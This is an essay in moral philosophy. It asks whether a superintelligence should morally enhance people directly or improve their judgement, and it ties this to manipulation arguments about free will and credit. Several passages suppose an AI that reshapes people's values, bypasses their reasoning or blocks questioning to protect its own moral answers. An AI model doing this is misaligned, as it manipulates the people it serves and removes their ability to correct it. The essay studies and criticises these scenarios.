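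Schaefer also thinks that working out what is right is valuable in itself, and that people do less of it when nobody disagrees. Staged debates would not replace real ones, because nobody in them would seriously consider that they might be wrong. Schaefer suggests that convictions a person reaches by reasoning are better than those she has by nature, and that both are better than those she has because of another agent's will.

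Supporters of direct enhancement can reply that a morally stagnant society is better than an extinct one. Schaefer answers that a society unable to correct its values may fail to avoid the next catastrophe, but admits that the objections may not be decisive if humanity's survival is at stake.

A superintelligence might claim to be far less fallible than Marcus Aurelius. Schaefer sees no general reason to trust an enhancer's basic moral intuitions over anyone else's, because nobody can check them without making further moral assumptions. An AI with an excellent record in mathematics and prediction would have earned some trust on moral questions that depend on facts or long chains of reasoning. That record would be much weaker evidence that it was right about, for example, whether many people's headaches could ever outweigh one person's death.

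### The abilities of a good moral judge

Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, set out what an indirect enhancer should improve. They build on a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, who defined competent moral judges by their abilities and not by their conclusions. Their list has six items:

- **Logical competence.** Someone may think that every corrupt politician should be punished, that her favourite politician is slightly corrupt, and that he should go free. She needs to see that she cannot keep all three beliefs.
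- **Conceptual understanding.** To apply a rule against killing, a person needs a clear idea of what counts as killing and how much weight the rule has.
- **Empirical competence.** Whether a senator deserves punishment for taking a bribe depends on whether he took one, so a good judge remembers accurately and weighs evidence well.
- **Openness to revision.** Finding a flaw in one's views is useless if one refuses to change them.
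- **Empathetic understanding.** Someone judging whether torture is ever permissible should be able to imagine what it is like to undergo it.
- **Avoiding bias.** A good judge ignores factors that are morally irrelevant.

Mara seems mainly to lack the last two. She has let the bonus affect what she believes about the defect, and she has not pictured anybody using the product.

Schaefer and Savulescu claim only that improving these abilities makes people more likely to judge correctly. A person with all six might still be unreliable, particularly if she starts from terrible moral premises. They discuss Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery but cannot bring himself to do it. If Huck had been more logical, he might have handed Jim over.

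They reply that the other abilities would pull Huck the opposite way, making him more likely to see through false claims about race, to understand what slavery would do to Jim, and to question what his society had taught him. They add that people who remove a contradiction make some progress even if they are as likely to drop the true belief as the false one, since they no longer hold beliefs that cannot all be true. That is not much comfort, because a slave owner who realises he has no good reason for treating two groups differently can become consistent by enslaving both.

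### Whether the list is neutral

Schaefer and Savulescu want a list that people with very different moral views could accept. They chose empathy over sympathy because sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, which already involves a moral position. Even so, people who vividly understand torture will probably be less willing to allow it. This seems acceptable, since on most moral views the effect of torture on its victims is relevant to whether it is wrong.

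Avoiding bias causes more trouble, because deciding which factors are irrelevant is itself a moral question. People disagree about whether favouring one's own country is a bias or a legitimate loyalty, and Mara's colleagues might say the same about favouring one's own firm. Schaefer and Savulescu offer a narrower definition, on which a person is biased only if something she considers irrelevant influences her. This is more neutral, but it means that a racist who sincerely thinks race matters is not biased. They reply that such racists are rare, but a shaper that wanted everyone to be reliably good could not ignore them.

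A human teacher can usually train students to reason without knowing what they will conclude. A superintelligence might be able to predict that Mara will put her colleagues first if it improves her empathy before her logic, and the product's users first if it starts with her logic. It would then know which conclusion it was bringing about, even if it had no wish to influence her. It could let Mara choose the order, or choose by a general rule without looking at the predictions, but it would have to deliberately refrain from steering her.

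Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the superintelligence had held back from installing moral conclusions. Schaefer concedes that indirect enhancers cannot measure success by whether people reach the right moral conclusions, because they would be judging by their own moral views. They can test whether Mara notices contradictions more often, but not whether she has become a better judge of right and wrong.

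### Emotions that get in the way

Some interventions change a person's emotions without changing her conclusions or her reasoning ability. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, proposed weakening "counter-moral emotions", which are emotions that are bad motives on any plausible moral theory or that interfere with good motives. His examples are aversion to certain racial groups and impulses to violent aggression. The claim covers only some emotions in some circumstances. Impulsive aggression, for example, may be needed when someone attacks a stranger in the street.

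Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, describes James, a judge who grew up among racists. James knows that feelings left over from his childhood still lead him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and he can take a drug that would reduce the influence of those feelings. Douglas thinks the drug might make him freer, since it would remove an obstacle to judging as he thinks he should. Schaefer could accept this case too, because James chooses the treatment himself and it serves a judgement he has already made.

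Harris objects that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, unlike a brute reaction such as a fear of spiders. The obvious remedies are therefore education and better reasoning, which have greatly reduced racism over the past century. Harris also holds that people who act morally must be able to defend what they do. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes Harris as saying that it would never be enough to reply "I just felt like it."

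James can explain why race should not affect a defendant's sentence, and he could have explained it before he took the drug. Douglas also points out that a treatment need not address the cause of a problem. Painkillers relieve pain without healing the injury, and gradual exposure can cure a fear of spiders without correcting the person's beliefs about venom. Douglas cites psychological research in which people's automatic racial bias was unrelated to whether they believed racial stereotypes. If that is right, some people could learn that all their stereotypes were false and still have the automatic bias.

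Harris's worry that such interventions are too blunt is harder to answer. A drug that reduced strong aversions might also reduce the horror we ought to feel at someone who tortures the people we love. Douglas accepts the danger and gives some history. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado, who had stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, hoped the technique could help create a less cruel kind of person. Within months other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots, and doctors later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

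Strengthening a good emotion can also go wrong. Persson and Savulescu deny that boosting sympathy bypasses reason, because by this they mean increasing people's capacity to feel sympathy in response to reasons for it. But in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2018) doubt that increasing empathy would reliably improve anyone. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that many people would send money to prolong the life of one six-year-old girl, but few would respond to a report that underfunded hospitals would let more people die. Earp and colleagues would prefer to strengthen people's control over their empathy, so that they can feel it when it helps and set it aside when it misleads. They imagine someone reading Tolstoy after taking a pill that makes the moral lessons easier to absorb. Similarly, Mara might take something for her anxiety about money to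 help her pay attention to reports of past accidents, but her reasons would come from the reports.

### The comparison with upbringing

Parents teach children to share long before the children can understand why. Earp and colleagues therefore doubt that direct enhancement is clearly worse than ordinary moral education. Pugh makes a related comparison in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, using the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle. Under this principle, we should judge an intervention in someone's mind by its benefits and drawbacks, whether it works through the brain or through the person's surroundings.

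Pugh's best example is a naval prison that painted its holding cells a shade of pink after studies suggested that looking at it made people less aggressive. Violent confrontations fell, but the prisoners did not choose the paint or reason their way to being calmer. If a drug would wrong them by bypassing their reason, the paint seems to have wronged them too.

Critics of moral drugs therefore face a dilemma. If they say that the freedom at stake is extremely valuable, painting a prison cell pink looks like a grave violation. If they say that it is only moderately valuable, preventing violence may be worth the loss. One way out comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that what matters is whether the person can answer back, as a patient in cognitive behavioural therapy can when she challenges her therapist. Pugh replies that, by this standard, painting the cell would still be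 wrong, because a prisoner cannot argue with a wall.

Habermas's test explains why upbringing usually seems acceptable. Children cannot challenge everything their parents teach them, but they can reject much of it later, and many do. Mara would need the same opportunity after an overnight change. Parents also disagree with one another, so their children grow up with different values and can notice one another's mistakes. If a single superintelligence shaped everyone, people might lose this check on their mistakes, even if the superintelligence treated each of them as gently as a good parent would.

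### Good judges who disagree or do wrong

Schaefer would welcome continued disagreement after indirect enhancement. Mackie would not be satisfied, because he asked for people who always choose the good. If Mara and an equally careful colleague reach opposite conclusions about whether a defect is serious enough to report, both courses may be permissible, but if only one conclusion is right, at least one of them will probably do the wrong thing. A shaper that relies on people's own judgement therefore has to accept that some of them will make honest mistakes.

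People also act against their own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. Schaefer counts reducing akrasia as indirect enhancement, because it helps Mara act on her conclusions without prescribing them. Schaefer would also allow people to change their own unwanted desires directly, as long as nobody pressured them.

Huck is a problem here too, since a stronger will would have made him betray Jim. Schaefer thinks such cases are unusual, because people's considered judgements take more into account than their impulses do. That may be true on average, but the exceptions can be terrible. Douglas notes that Heinrich Himmler believed morality required exterminating the Jews, and therefore suppressing sympathy for them. A stronger will makes a man with such convictions more dangerous. A cautious shaper would improve people's judgement before their resolve, and would leave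 them able to hesitate.

### One wrong answer out of twenty

To see what is at stake in choosing between the two routes, suppose that a superintelligence has considered twenty moral questions and is right about nineteen. It is wrong about defects like Mara's. It thinks a firm should keep quiet whenever a recall would probably injure more people than the defect would, as it might if thousands of customers had to drive to a repair centre. Suppose that customers are in fact entitled to know about the risk and decide for themselves.

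The superintelligence gives one population the answers to all twenty moral questions. In another, it improves everyone's judgement, and 70% of people come to agree with it on each question. The population then debates the questions. In each round, a tenth of the people who are wrong about a question change their minds, and nobody who is right does.

| Share of people who are right | Given the answers | Given better judgement, at first | Given better judgement, after 18 rounds |
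|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 19 questions the AI has right | 100% | 70% | 95.5% |
| The question it has wrong | 0% | 30% | 89.5% |
| Average over all 20 | 95% | 68% | 95.2% |

The first population starts out doing much better. The population with better judgement catches up only after 18 rounds, which might take months or centuries, and people would suffer from the remaining errors in the meantime. If debate moved people away from the truth as often as towards it, it might never catch up. So the indirect route depends on the optimistic assumption that people who reason well tend to correct their mistakes.

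But the average does not show how the errors are distributed. In the first population, every engineer hides such defects with a clear conscience, and no regulator or journalist objects. When a customer is hurt, people regret it but do not see that anyone did wrong. By Wolf's standard, they may not be free on this question. In the second population, 30% of people object from the start, and after four rounds they are a majority. If the mistake concerned something more serious than defects, such as whether some group's suffering counts, a shared error could outweigh nineteen correct answers.

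The first population might also recover if the superintelligence left people's ability to reason intact. Someone would eventually ask why customers should not decide for themselves. To guarantee that everyone kept all twenty beliefs, the superintelligence would have to prevent such questioning, which would protect its mistake as firmly as its correct answers. It could not easily protect only the correct ones, because it does not know which answer is wrong. Even if it had a 95% chance of being right about each question, and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 36% chance of being right about all twenty.

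It could instead tell people its answers, explain its reasons and let them decide. That would probably get more people to the nineteen correct answers quickly, while leaving some to criticise the mistaken twentieth. But people might defer to it, or it might argue so well for its mistake that hardly anyone resisted, as the experiments on AI persuasion suggest it could.

### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

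In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", an AI system that would learn a user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and tell her which choice best fitted those principles. If Mara told it that she cared about safety, it could point out that hiding the defect conflicted with that. But it would take a user's principles largely as given, so it would do little for someone whose principles were bad.

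*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues for an assistant called SocrAI, which would question people as Socrates did. SocrAI would remain neutral about which values people should hold, because values its designers steered a user towards would not really be the user's own. But it would be committed to standards of good reasoning, including some from Schaefer and Savulescu's list. It might ask Mara whether she would find her evidence of safety convincing if reporting the defect would earn her a bonus. She would have to supply the answer, and with practice she might learn to ask herself such questions.

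However, asking people questions can also influence what they think. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. In an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. SocrAI could ask Mara about the users who might be hurt or about the colleagues who will lose their bonuses, and whichever it mentions first may influence her. It could reduce this problem by asking about both and telling her that the order might matter.

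### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way for a superintelligence to use humanity's better judgement without first improving anyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. For example, a man might ask for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, an AI that acts on what he would want if he knew more would give him box B.

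This would guard against some of the errors that worried Schaefer, because the AI would not simply impose its designers' values. An AI built by slave owners would be meant to find out what they would think of slavery if they understood it better. But the AI would have to decide what counts as thinking better or growing up well, which raises the problem of neutrality again. If the improved versions of people still disagreed, the AI would have no common answer to act on.

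The people would not have done any of the reasoning themselves. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that a wiser Mara would want to be honest about defects. If it uses this prediction to install the belief that she must report them, she ends up with a conclusion she would have reached if she were wiser, but she hasn't reasoned her way to it. Schaefer's concern about error would then be weaker, but the concern about reasoning for oneself would be just as strong. The AI could instead show her the considerations that would have persuaded the wiser Mara and see whether they persuade her.

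### When an AI may change what people want

An AI that talks to people regularly will influence their preferences even if nobody intends it to. Kanwal and Tran therefore reject the common assumption that an AI should find out what people want and then satisfy it. They distinguish a person's passing wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values, all of which can change and conflict. They propose judging an AI by how it affects these over time. The changes should be coherent, well grounded in evidence and free from manipulation, and people should endorse them on reflection. The AI should also leave people more capable of acting under uncertainty.

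Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, similarly distinguish changing one's values after reconsidering what matters from drifting under pressure or manipulation. They argue that a ranking of someone's preferences doesn't show which has happened. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. To tell the difference, an AI would need to represent why people value things as well as what they choose.

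Mara's endorsement is a weak safeguard, since a shaper that changed her values could also make her glad of the change. Asking her beforehand would be more informative, as would telling her afterwards exactly what the shaper did and offering to reverse it. Neither test is conclusive, because she might refuse beforehand out of greed, and afterwards she would judge the offer by her new values.

AI developers have begun to write rules about how their models may influence people. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says they should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and good arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that even small nudges could have a large effect on society. This resembles Schaefer's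 concern about scale. Anthropic allows that Claude may come to understand ethics better than people do, and hopes that it would then help them through dialogue and argument. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that the assistant should not steer users to serve its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts.

These documents describe the companies' aims, and a model may not always follow them. A model that followed them could show Mara her test data, ask why she trusts the data less than her hopes, and give its honest opinion if she wanted it. If she still decided to hide the defect, the model could refuse to help her write the report, but it could not trick her into changing her mind.

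## Whether responsibility passes to whoever shaped the person

Suppose an AI alters Mara's motives and she reports the defect. When her colleagues praise her, she could reasonably ask whether they should praise the AI instead. If she later lies about something else, she may want the AI to take the blame. Theologians have long faced the same question about blame, because many believe God determines everything people do.

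### God as the author of sin

In *The Challenges of Divine Determinism*, Furlong examines the view that God has determined every event. If that is true, God determined Mara's decision to hide the defect, which seems to make him the author of her sin. Flew compared such a God to a puppeteer, and nobody blames a puppet for hitting another puppet. Unlike a puppet, Mara has reasons for what she does, and she might have acted differently if the bonus had been smaller. But on this view God also determined which reasons she would have and how strongly they would move her.

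Furlong (2019), in *Divine Determinism and the Author of Sin Objection*, takes the charge to mean that God causes sin. An old reply is that evil is only a privation, the absence of something that ought to be there, as blindness is the absence of sight. A sin then consists of an act and a defect in the act, and God causes only the act. Furlong thinks a modest version of this reply fails even if its main claims are true, and seems to prefer a stronger version on which privations have no causes. The stronger version is hard to accept in Mara's case. Her wrong is an absence, a paragraph missing from a test report. If a burglar had deleted the paragraph, we would say he caused its absence.

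The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* lists another reply, which distinguishes causing evil from permitting it. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown permits the death, while one who holds the swimmer under causes it. The distinction does little to defend a God who determines everything, because he never merely lets something else settle what happens. It does more to defend a superintelligence, which did not make Mara or her firm. If the superintelligence leaves her alone and she hides the defect, it has permitted the wrong but not caused it, though it may still have to explain why it did nothing, as would the lifeguard who watched.

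Believers also appeal to God's intentions. In Genesis, Joseph's brothers sell him into slavery out of jealousy, and he later tells them that they meant it for evil but God meant it for good. God might therefore determine a wicked act without sharing the wickedness, much as a surgeon can cut someone open without being cruel. This helps answer whether God is blameworthy, which Furlong treats separately from whether God causes sin. But it does not explain how the brothers can be to blame for what God determined they would do.

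Even if people shaped by God are to blame for what they do, God may not be entitled to blame them. *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem* (Visala 2022) discusses the story in Exodus in which God hardens Pharaoh's heart and then punishes him for refusing to free the Israelites. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people lose their standing to blame a wrongdoer if they were involved in the wrong or if blaming would be hypocritical. God seems to lose his standing on both grounds, since he helped to bring about the refusal and wanted it to happen. If blaming someone also means asking him to explain himself, God would be asking Pharaoh for an explanation that God already has.

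Patrick Todd has turned this into an argument against compatibilism, described in De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). It seems absurd for God to blame a murderer whose crime God determined, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that the murderer is not blameworthy. Matt King objects that if this were the explanation, nobody else could blame the murderer either, whereas it seems especially wrong for God to do so. King's objection is a good one. If a father trains his son to steal and then denounces him as a thief, the father's behaviour is outrageous whether or not the son is to blame.

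### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument removes God from the story and starts with human manipulators. Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In every case he meets the main compatibilist conditions for freedom, so he acts on desires he wants to act on, he responds to reasons, and he can usually regulate his conduct by moral reasons. Something different determines his decision each time:

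1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and as a result he decides to kill her.
3. Plum's home and community trained him so rigorously that he came to reason in the same way, with the same result.
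4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. He reasons as he does in the other cases, but no one set out to make him that way.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He argues that no difference between one case and the next seems large enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and compatibilism is false. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in all four cases. It would make no difference if a machine that nobody had designed had done the neuroscientists' work.

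In *Divine Determinism and Free Will* (2019), Furlong proposes a variant that ends with God determining what Plum does. Some of the replies Furlong considers rely on the radical differences between God and human manipulators. Visala reports one such reply from Guillaume Bignon, who says God does not meddle with anyone's genes, surroundings or thoughts, but simply creates a world in which people act as they do. A superintelligence could not give this reply, because it would be meddling with Mara.

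### The goddess and the zygote

Alfred Mele's zygote argument leaves out any interference with a living person. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes the story. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can work out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She makes that zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane and self-controlled. He thinks carefully, judges that a certain act is best, and does what Diana planned. In outline, Mele's argument is:

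1. Ernie is neither free nor responsible, because of the way Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. In a deterministic universe, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ from that of a normal zygote in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele supports the second premise by imagining another deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms naturally and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Neither Ernie had any say over where his zygote came from. Mele does not endorse the conclusion and remains undecided about compatibilism.

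Kearns asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is determinism alone, the first premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If Diana's planning is part of the explanation, Ernie differs from ordinary people in a way that matters, and the second premise is false. This objection succeeds against Mele's wording, which includes an explanation of why Ernie is unfree. An incompatibilist could avoid it by claiming only that Ernie seems unfree and explaining why later. But that gives anyone who doesn't share the impression no reason to accept the first premise.

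A shaper that picked embryos to get honest engineers would be doing something like what Diana does, though with much less certainty.

### Holding manipulated people responsible

Michael McKenna uses the term "hard-line" for the reply that the manipulated person is responsible after all. Frankfurt gives an uncompromising version, holding that someone with a wholly new character is responsible for what it leads her to do. McKenna's own reply starts from Pereboom's fourth case, where Plum is an ordinary man, and works back to the first. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the fourth case. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, there is no decisive reason to deny it in the first case either. This does not prove that Plum is responsible, but it shows that someone who doubts Pereboom's verdict on the fourth case can extend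 that doubt to the first as easily as Pereboom extends his verdict from the first to the fourth.

McKenna also points to drastic changes that nobody plans. Some people who had no wish to devote themselves to parenting find that their priorities change completely when they see their newborn child. We still hold them responsible for what they do next. This gives the hard line some support, though the baby gives a new parent a reason to change, whereas the button gives Plum no new reason to kill anyone.

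Cyr's *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists* argues that when someone has designed a person from the start, compatibilists must take the hard line and accept that the person can still be responsible. Suppose Plum is a small boy who is tempted to snatch his sister's toy but leaves it alone because taking it would upset her. This is the first thing he is ever responsible for. He did not choose the values that led him to it, and compatibilists have to accept that he can be responsible anyway. An exact copy of the boy, programmed by neuroscientists, would have just as much control over his hand, so Cyr concludes that the copy would be equally responsible.

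If Cyr is right, Turner was wrong to say that a person acts unfreely when someone has arranged for her to act that way. Cyr thinks manipulators distract us, and borrows a comparison from Carolina Sartorio to make the point. Each member of a firing squad may feel less responsible because others are shooting too, but he is no less responsible for his own shot.

Cyr's argument works only if responsibility depends on control and awareness. Someone who thinks a person's history matters in its own right can accept that both boys have the same control but deny that they are equally responsible. Cyr finds this reply ad hoc without a deeper explanation of why history should matter.

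### Looking for a relevant difference

Philosophers who give what McKenna calls a "soft-line" reply agree that Plum is not responsible in the manipulation case but say that ordinary people in a deterministic world are different. Robyn Repko Waller thinks the difference is that the manipulators intend the act and succeed in producing it. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that manipulation keeps a person from being the causal source of what she does, which she ordinarily is.

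De Marco and Cyr describe a case that poses a problem for these views. Natalie is very kind until an electromagnetic storm changes her values one night. In the morning she deliberates and decides to kill her neighbour. If she is not responsible, something other than a manipulator's intentions must excuse her.

In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010) criticises an earlier version of the first case, in which the neuroscientists produce each of Plum's states from moment to moment. Demetriou argues that if they control his reasoning, he isn't regulating his own behaviour and so fails an ordinary compatibilist condition, but if he does regulate it, their influence is too weak to excuse him. Pereboom has since changed the case so that the neuroscientists only press a button before Plum reasons.

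Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, gives a soft-line reply to this newer version. He starts from an example by Christopher Peacocke in which a neurophysiologist reads your intentions and decides to send your muscles the signals needed to carry them out. Your arm moves as you intended, but only because somebody else chose to move it, so it seems wrong to say that you moved it intentionally. Buckareff argues that direct manipulation likewise inserts another person's intention into the process by which Plum makes up his mind. On this view, Plum does not intentionally decide to kill White, but people whose decisions are determined in the ordinary way do decide intentionally, because no other person's intention intervenes.

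The comparison is less convincing when somebody presses a button before Plum begins to deliberate. The comparison would fit an AI that steered Mara's thinking while she wrote her report. But if the AI changed her on Tuesday night and then left, no one else's decision would come between her deliberation on Wednesday and the report.

Libertarians also need an account of manipulation. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case from Mele in which manipulators replace a kind woman's values overnight. The woman, Paru, dislikes her twin neighbours. The next day nothing determines whether she kills one twin, kills the other or falls unconscious, and she kills one of them. If she is not responsible, it cannot be because her choice was determined. For the same reason, leaving some chance in Mara's decision to report would not be enough to make that decision her own.

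### Values with the wrong history

Some compatibilists take a soft line on sudden changes and a hard line on design from birth. Mele illustrates sudden change by comparing two killers. Chuck used to enjoy torturing animals but had some misgivings, so he freely set out to rid himself of those misgivings and succeeded. He later kills a homeless man. Sweet Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erased her values one night and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George, reflects on it, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon.

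Sally and Chuck have the same relevant values when they kill, and they may be equally good at reasoning. Many people still blame only Chuck. If those people are right, the difference in blame must depend on how each killer got those values.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Mele suggests a negative condition. People must not have values that they cannot shed and that they got through a process that bypassed their ability to assess them. He doesn't require people to have created their own values, which would be too demanding. The psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to assess Chuck's values, so if she cannot shed them, she fails the condition. Ernie passes because Diana finished her work before he had that ability. So Mele thinks that a compatibilist who wants to resist the zygote argument must say that Ernie is responsible.

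*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to whether she is responsible. On this view, Sally's history may make us pity her, but her act of killing still expresses what she values now.

Mele's condition would allow a shaper to strengthen Mara's concern for strangers overnight, as long as she could still examine that concern and give it up. To guarantee that she kept it, the shaper would have to remove this ability or be sure that she would never use it.

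### How people judge manipulated wrongdoers

Several experiments have tested whether people excuse wrongdoers manipulated by someone else. In Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality*, 78 American adults read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. A city goes hungry, and a group of workers raid a village, steal food and murder innocent people. In one version the government planned all this to start a war, while in the other it destroyed the supplies by mistake. Nothing suggests that the workers know of any plan, so their situation is the same in both versions.

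People's average agreement that the workers were to blame fell from 5.32 to 4.35 when the government had planned the attack, while their agreement that the government was to blame rose from 5.05 to 6.27.

In a second study, with 334 people, the scenarios differed much less. The government always wanted the workers to attack a village called Shaki, and the workers attacked either Shaki or a different village. The workers' average blame rating was 3.89 when they did what the government wanted and 4.27 when they did not. The difference is small, but it shows that judgements can depend on whether an act fits somebody else's plan. Blame ratings for the government hardly changed (6.05 and 6.01).

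This suggests that blame is not a fixed quantity that moves from one party to another. Phillips and Shaw tested the idea directly with 405 people and four stories. People's belief that the manipulator had *made* the other person act partly explained why they blamed that person less, but their view of how wrongly the manipulator had acted did not. This analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the main comparison.

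*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2016) reports seven experiments, each with 480 people, on which features of manipulation affect these attributions. All seven used versions of the same six stories. In one, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee far below. A businessman at the table jumps up and knocks the table over, and a man called Cedric hits his head and dies.

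In the first experiment, the tourist drops a pill that makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he kills Cedric on purpose. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut by accident, and the businessman kills Cedric on purpose to avoid being scalded. People rated the man's responsibility from 1 to 7, and across all six stories the average was 3.52 with manipulation and 5.74 without it.

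The later experiments added one feature of manipulation at a time. It made no significant difference to the second person's responsibility whether the first was a human being, acted intentionally or foresaw how the second would react. The features that did reduce it were these:

| What the first person did | Second person's responsibility without this feature | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's action | 4.93 | 4.53 |
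| Also intended the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also bypassed the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The last two rows cover only stories in which the second person meant to kill. Bypassing had by far the largest effect, and it also reduced ratings of the second person's free will from 5.23 to 2.78. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that manipulation arguments fail if they rely on ordinary intuitions. People excuse someone mainly when a manipulator has bypassed his reasoning, and determinism does not do that.

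However, the businessman who would rather kill a man than be scalded already has appalling values, whereas the pill gives a murderous desire to someone who may have been decent. People may have been responding to this difference as well as to bypassing. The experiments also included no one like Ernie, whose designer bypassed nothing.

In one of three experiments in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) tested Mele's story about Sally. When psychologists had given Sally cruel values, 58% of people denied that she was morally responsible, compared with 2.9% when she had made herself cruel. But about a third of those who read the manipulation story still held her responsible, so the hard line is closer to common opinion than it may seem.

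### Who gets the credit for an honest report

All these experiments were about wrongdoing. Taylor and Maranges suspected that people would not praise Sally if she had been cruel and psychologists had made her kind, but they did not test this.

Visala compares two explanations of why people excuse victims of manipulation, and they lead to different predictions about a case like Mara's. On Chandra Sripada's explanation, people see manipulation as damaging the victim's mind, so they should praise Mara as long as the shaper has left her thinking as clearly as before. On Gunnar Björnsson's, people excuse someone when the ultimate explanation of what she did lies outside her control, so they should give Mara less credit even if the shaper has improved her mind in every way. An experiment could distinguish between the two by telling participants that a shaper had made someone good without impairing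 her judgement.

Philosophers disagree about the reverse of Sally's story. Suppose the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values, and he does charitable things he would once have found unthinkable. According to De Marco and Cyr, many people will judge that he deserves no credit. Dana Nelkin and Ann Whittle think he deserves credit because, like Wolf, they hold that responsibility requires only the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons.

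Applied to Mara's report, the main views give roughly these answers:

| View | A shaper changes Mara overnight | A shaper designed Mara before birth |
|---|---|---|
| Pereboom | No credit | No credit |
| Frankfurt | Credit | Credit |
| Wolf and Nelkin | Credit, if she acts for the right reasons | Credit, if she acts for the right reasons |
| Mele's historical condition | No credit if she cannot shed her new values | Does not rule out credit |
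| Turner | No credit if the shaper determined the report in order to get it | No credit, for the same reason |

The "no credit" answers concern what she deserves. Even Pereboom could think it useful to thank her, since gratitude might encourage other engineers.

One of McKenna's suggestions narrows the disagreement. People who have suddenly been changed by someone else may be just as responsible as anyone for what they do afterwards, but responsible for fewer things, because they did not help form the characters they act from. Mara could then take credit for reporting the defect, and the shaper for her honesty. This seems right if she weighed the evidence herself on Wednesday and the shaper had no part in that. It seems less right if the shaper changed her to get this report, since it aimed at the act as well as the trait.

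We can also credit the shaper without giving Mara less credit. In Murray and Lombrozo's study, people gave both men high responsibility ratings when the tourist got the businessman to kill Cedric just by dropping a nut. Across the six stories, the manipulator averaged 5.90 for responsibility and the person who did the killing averaged 5.42. Praise may work similarly. If a teacher persuades a student to admit to cheating, we can admire the teacher without admiring the student any less. But the teacher gave the student reasons. A shaper that bypassed Mara's reasoning would have a weaker claim to share credit with her, because it would be closer to having produced her honesty on its own.

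The credit a shaper deserves also depends on its reasons. An AI might make Mara honest because it cares about the people who use the product, or because a recall by her firm would help a rival company that the AI's owner has shares in. Her report could be equally admirable in both cases, but the AI's conduct would be less admirable in the second.

Reid's claim that an act belongs to whoever caused the choice would transfer all the credit from Mara to the shaper, but the transfer might not stop there. A superintelligence would have got its values from training, so by the same reasoning the credit would pass to its developers, and from them to their parents and teachers. If determinism is true, the credit passes back to events before anyone was born, and nobody has earned it. God could stop the regress, since no one made him, but an AI could stop it only if it had some control over its values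 that its makers did not determine. Someone who thinks a superintelligence can deserve credit despite its training therefore needs to explain why Mara can't deserve it despite how the superintelligence changed her.

### Wrongs that a reshaped person still commits

A shaper that makes wrongdoing rare without ruling it out will sometimes be responsible for the wrongs that still occur. Suppose Mara would have hidden five defects in her career if left alone, but hides only one after the shaper makes her more compassionate.

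If hiding the defect is one of the original five wrongs, the shaper has reduced the harm she does but failed to prevent this wrong. People injured by the defect are no worse off than if the shaper had never changed her. They can ask why it did not do more, but it did not make her hide the defect. She did so out of her remaining greed, and she seems as responsible for acting on it as she was before.

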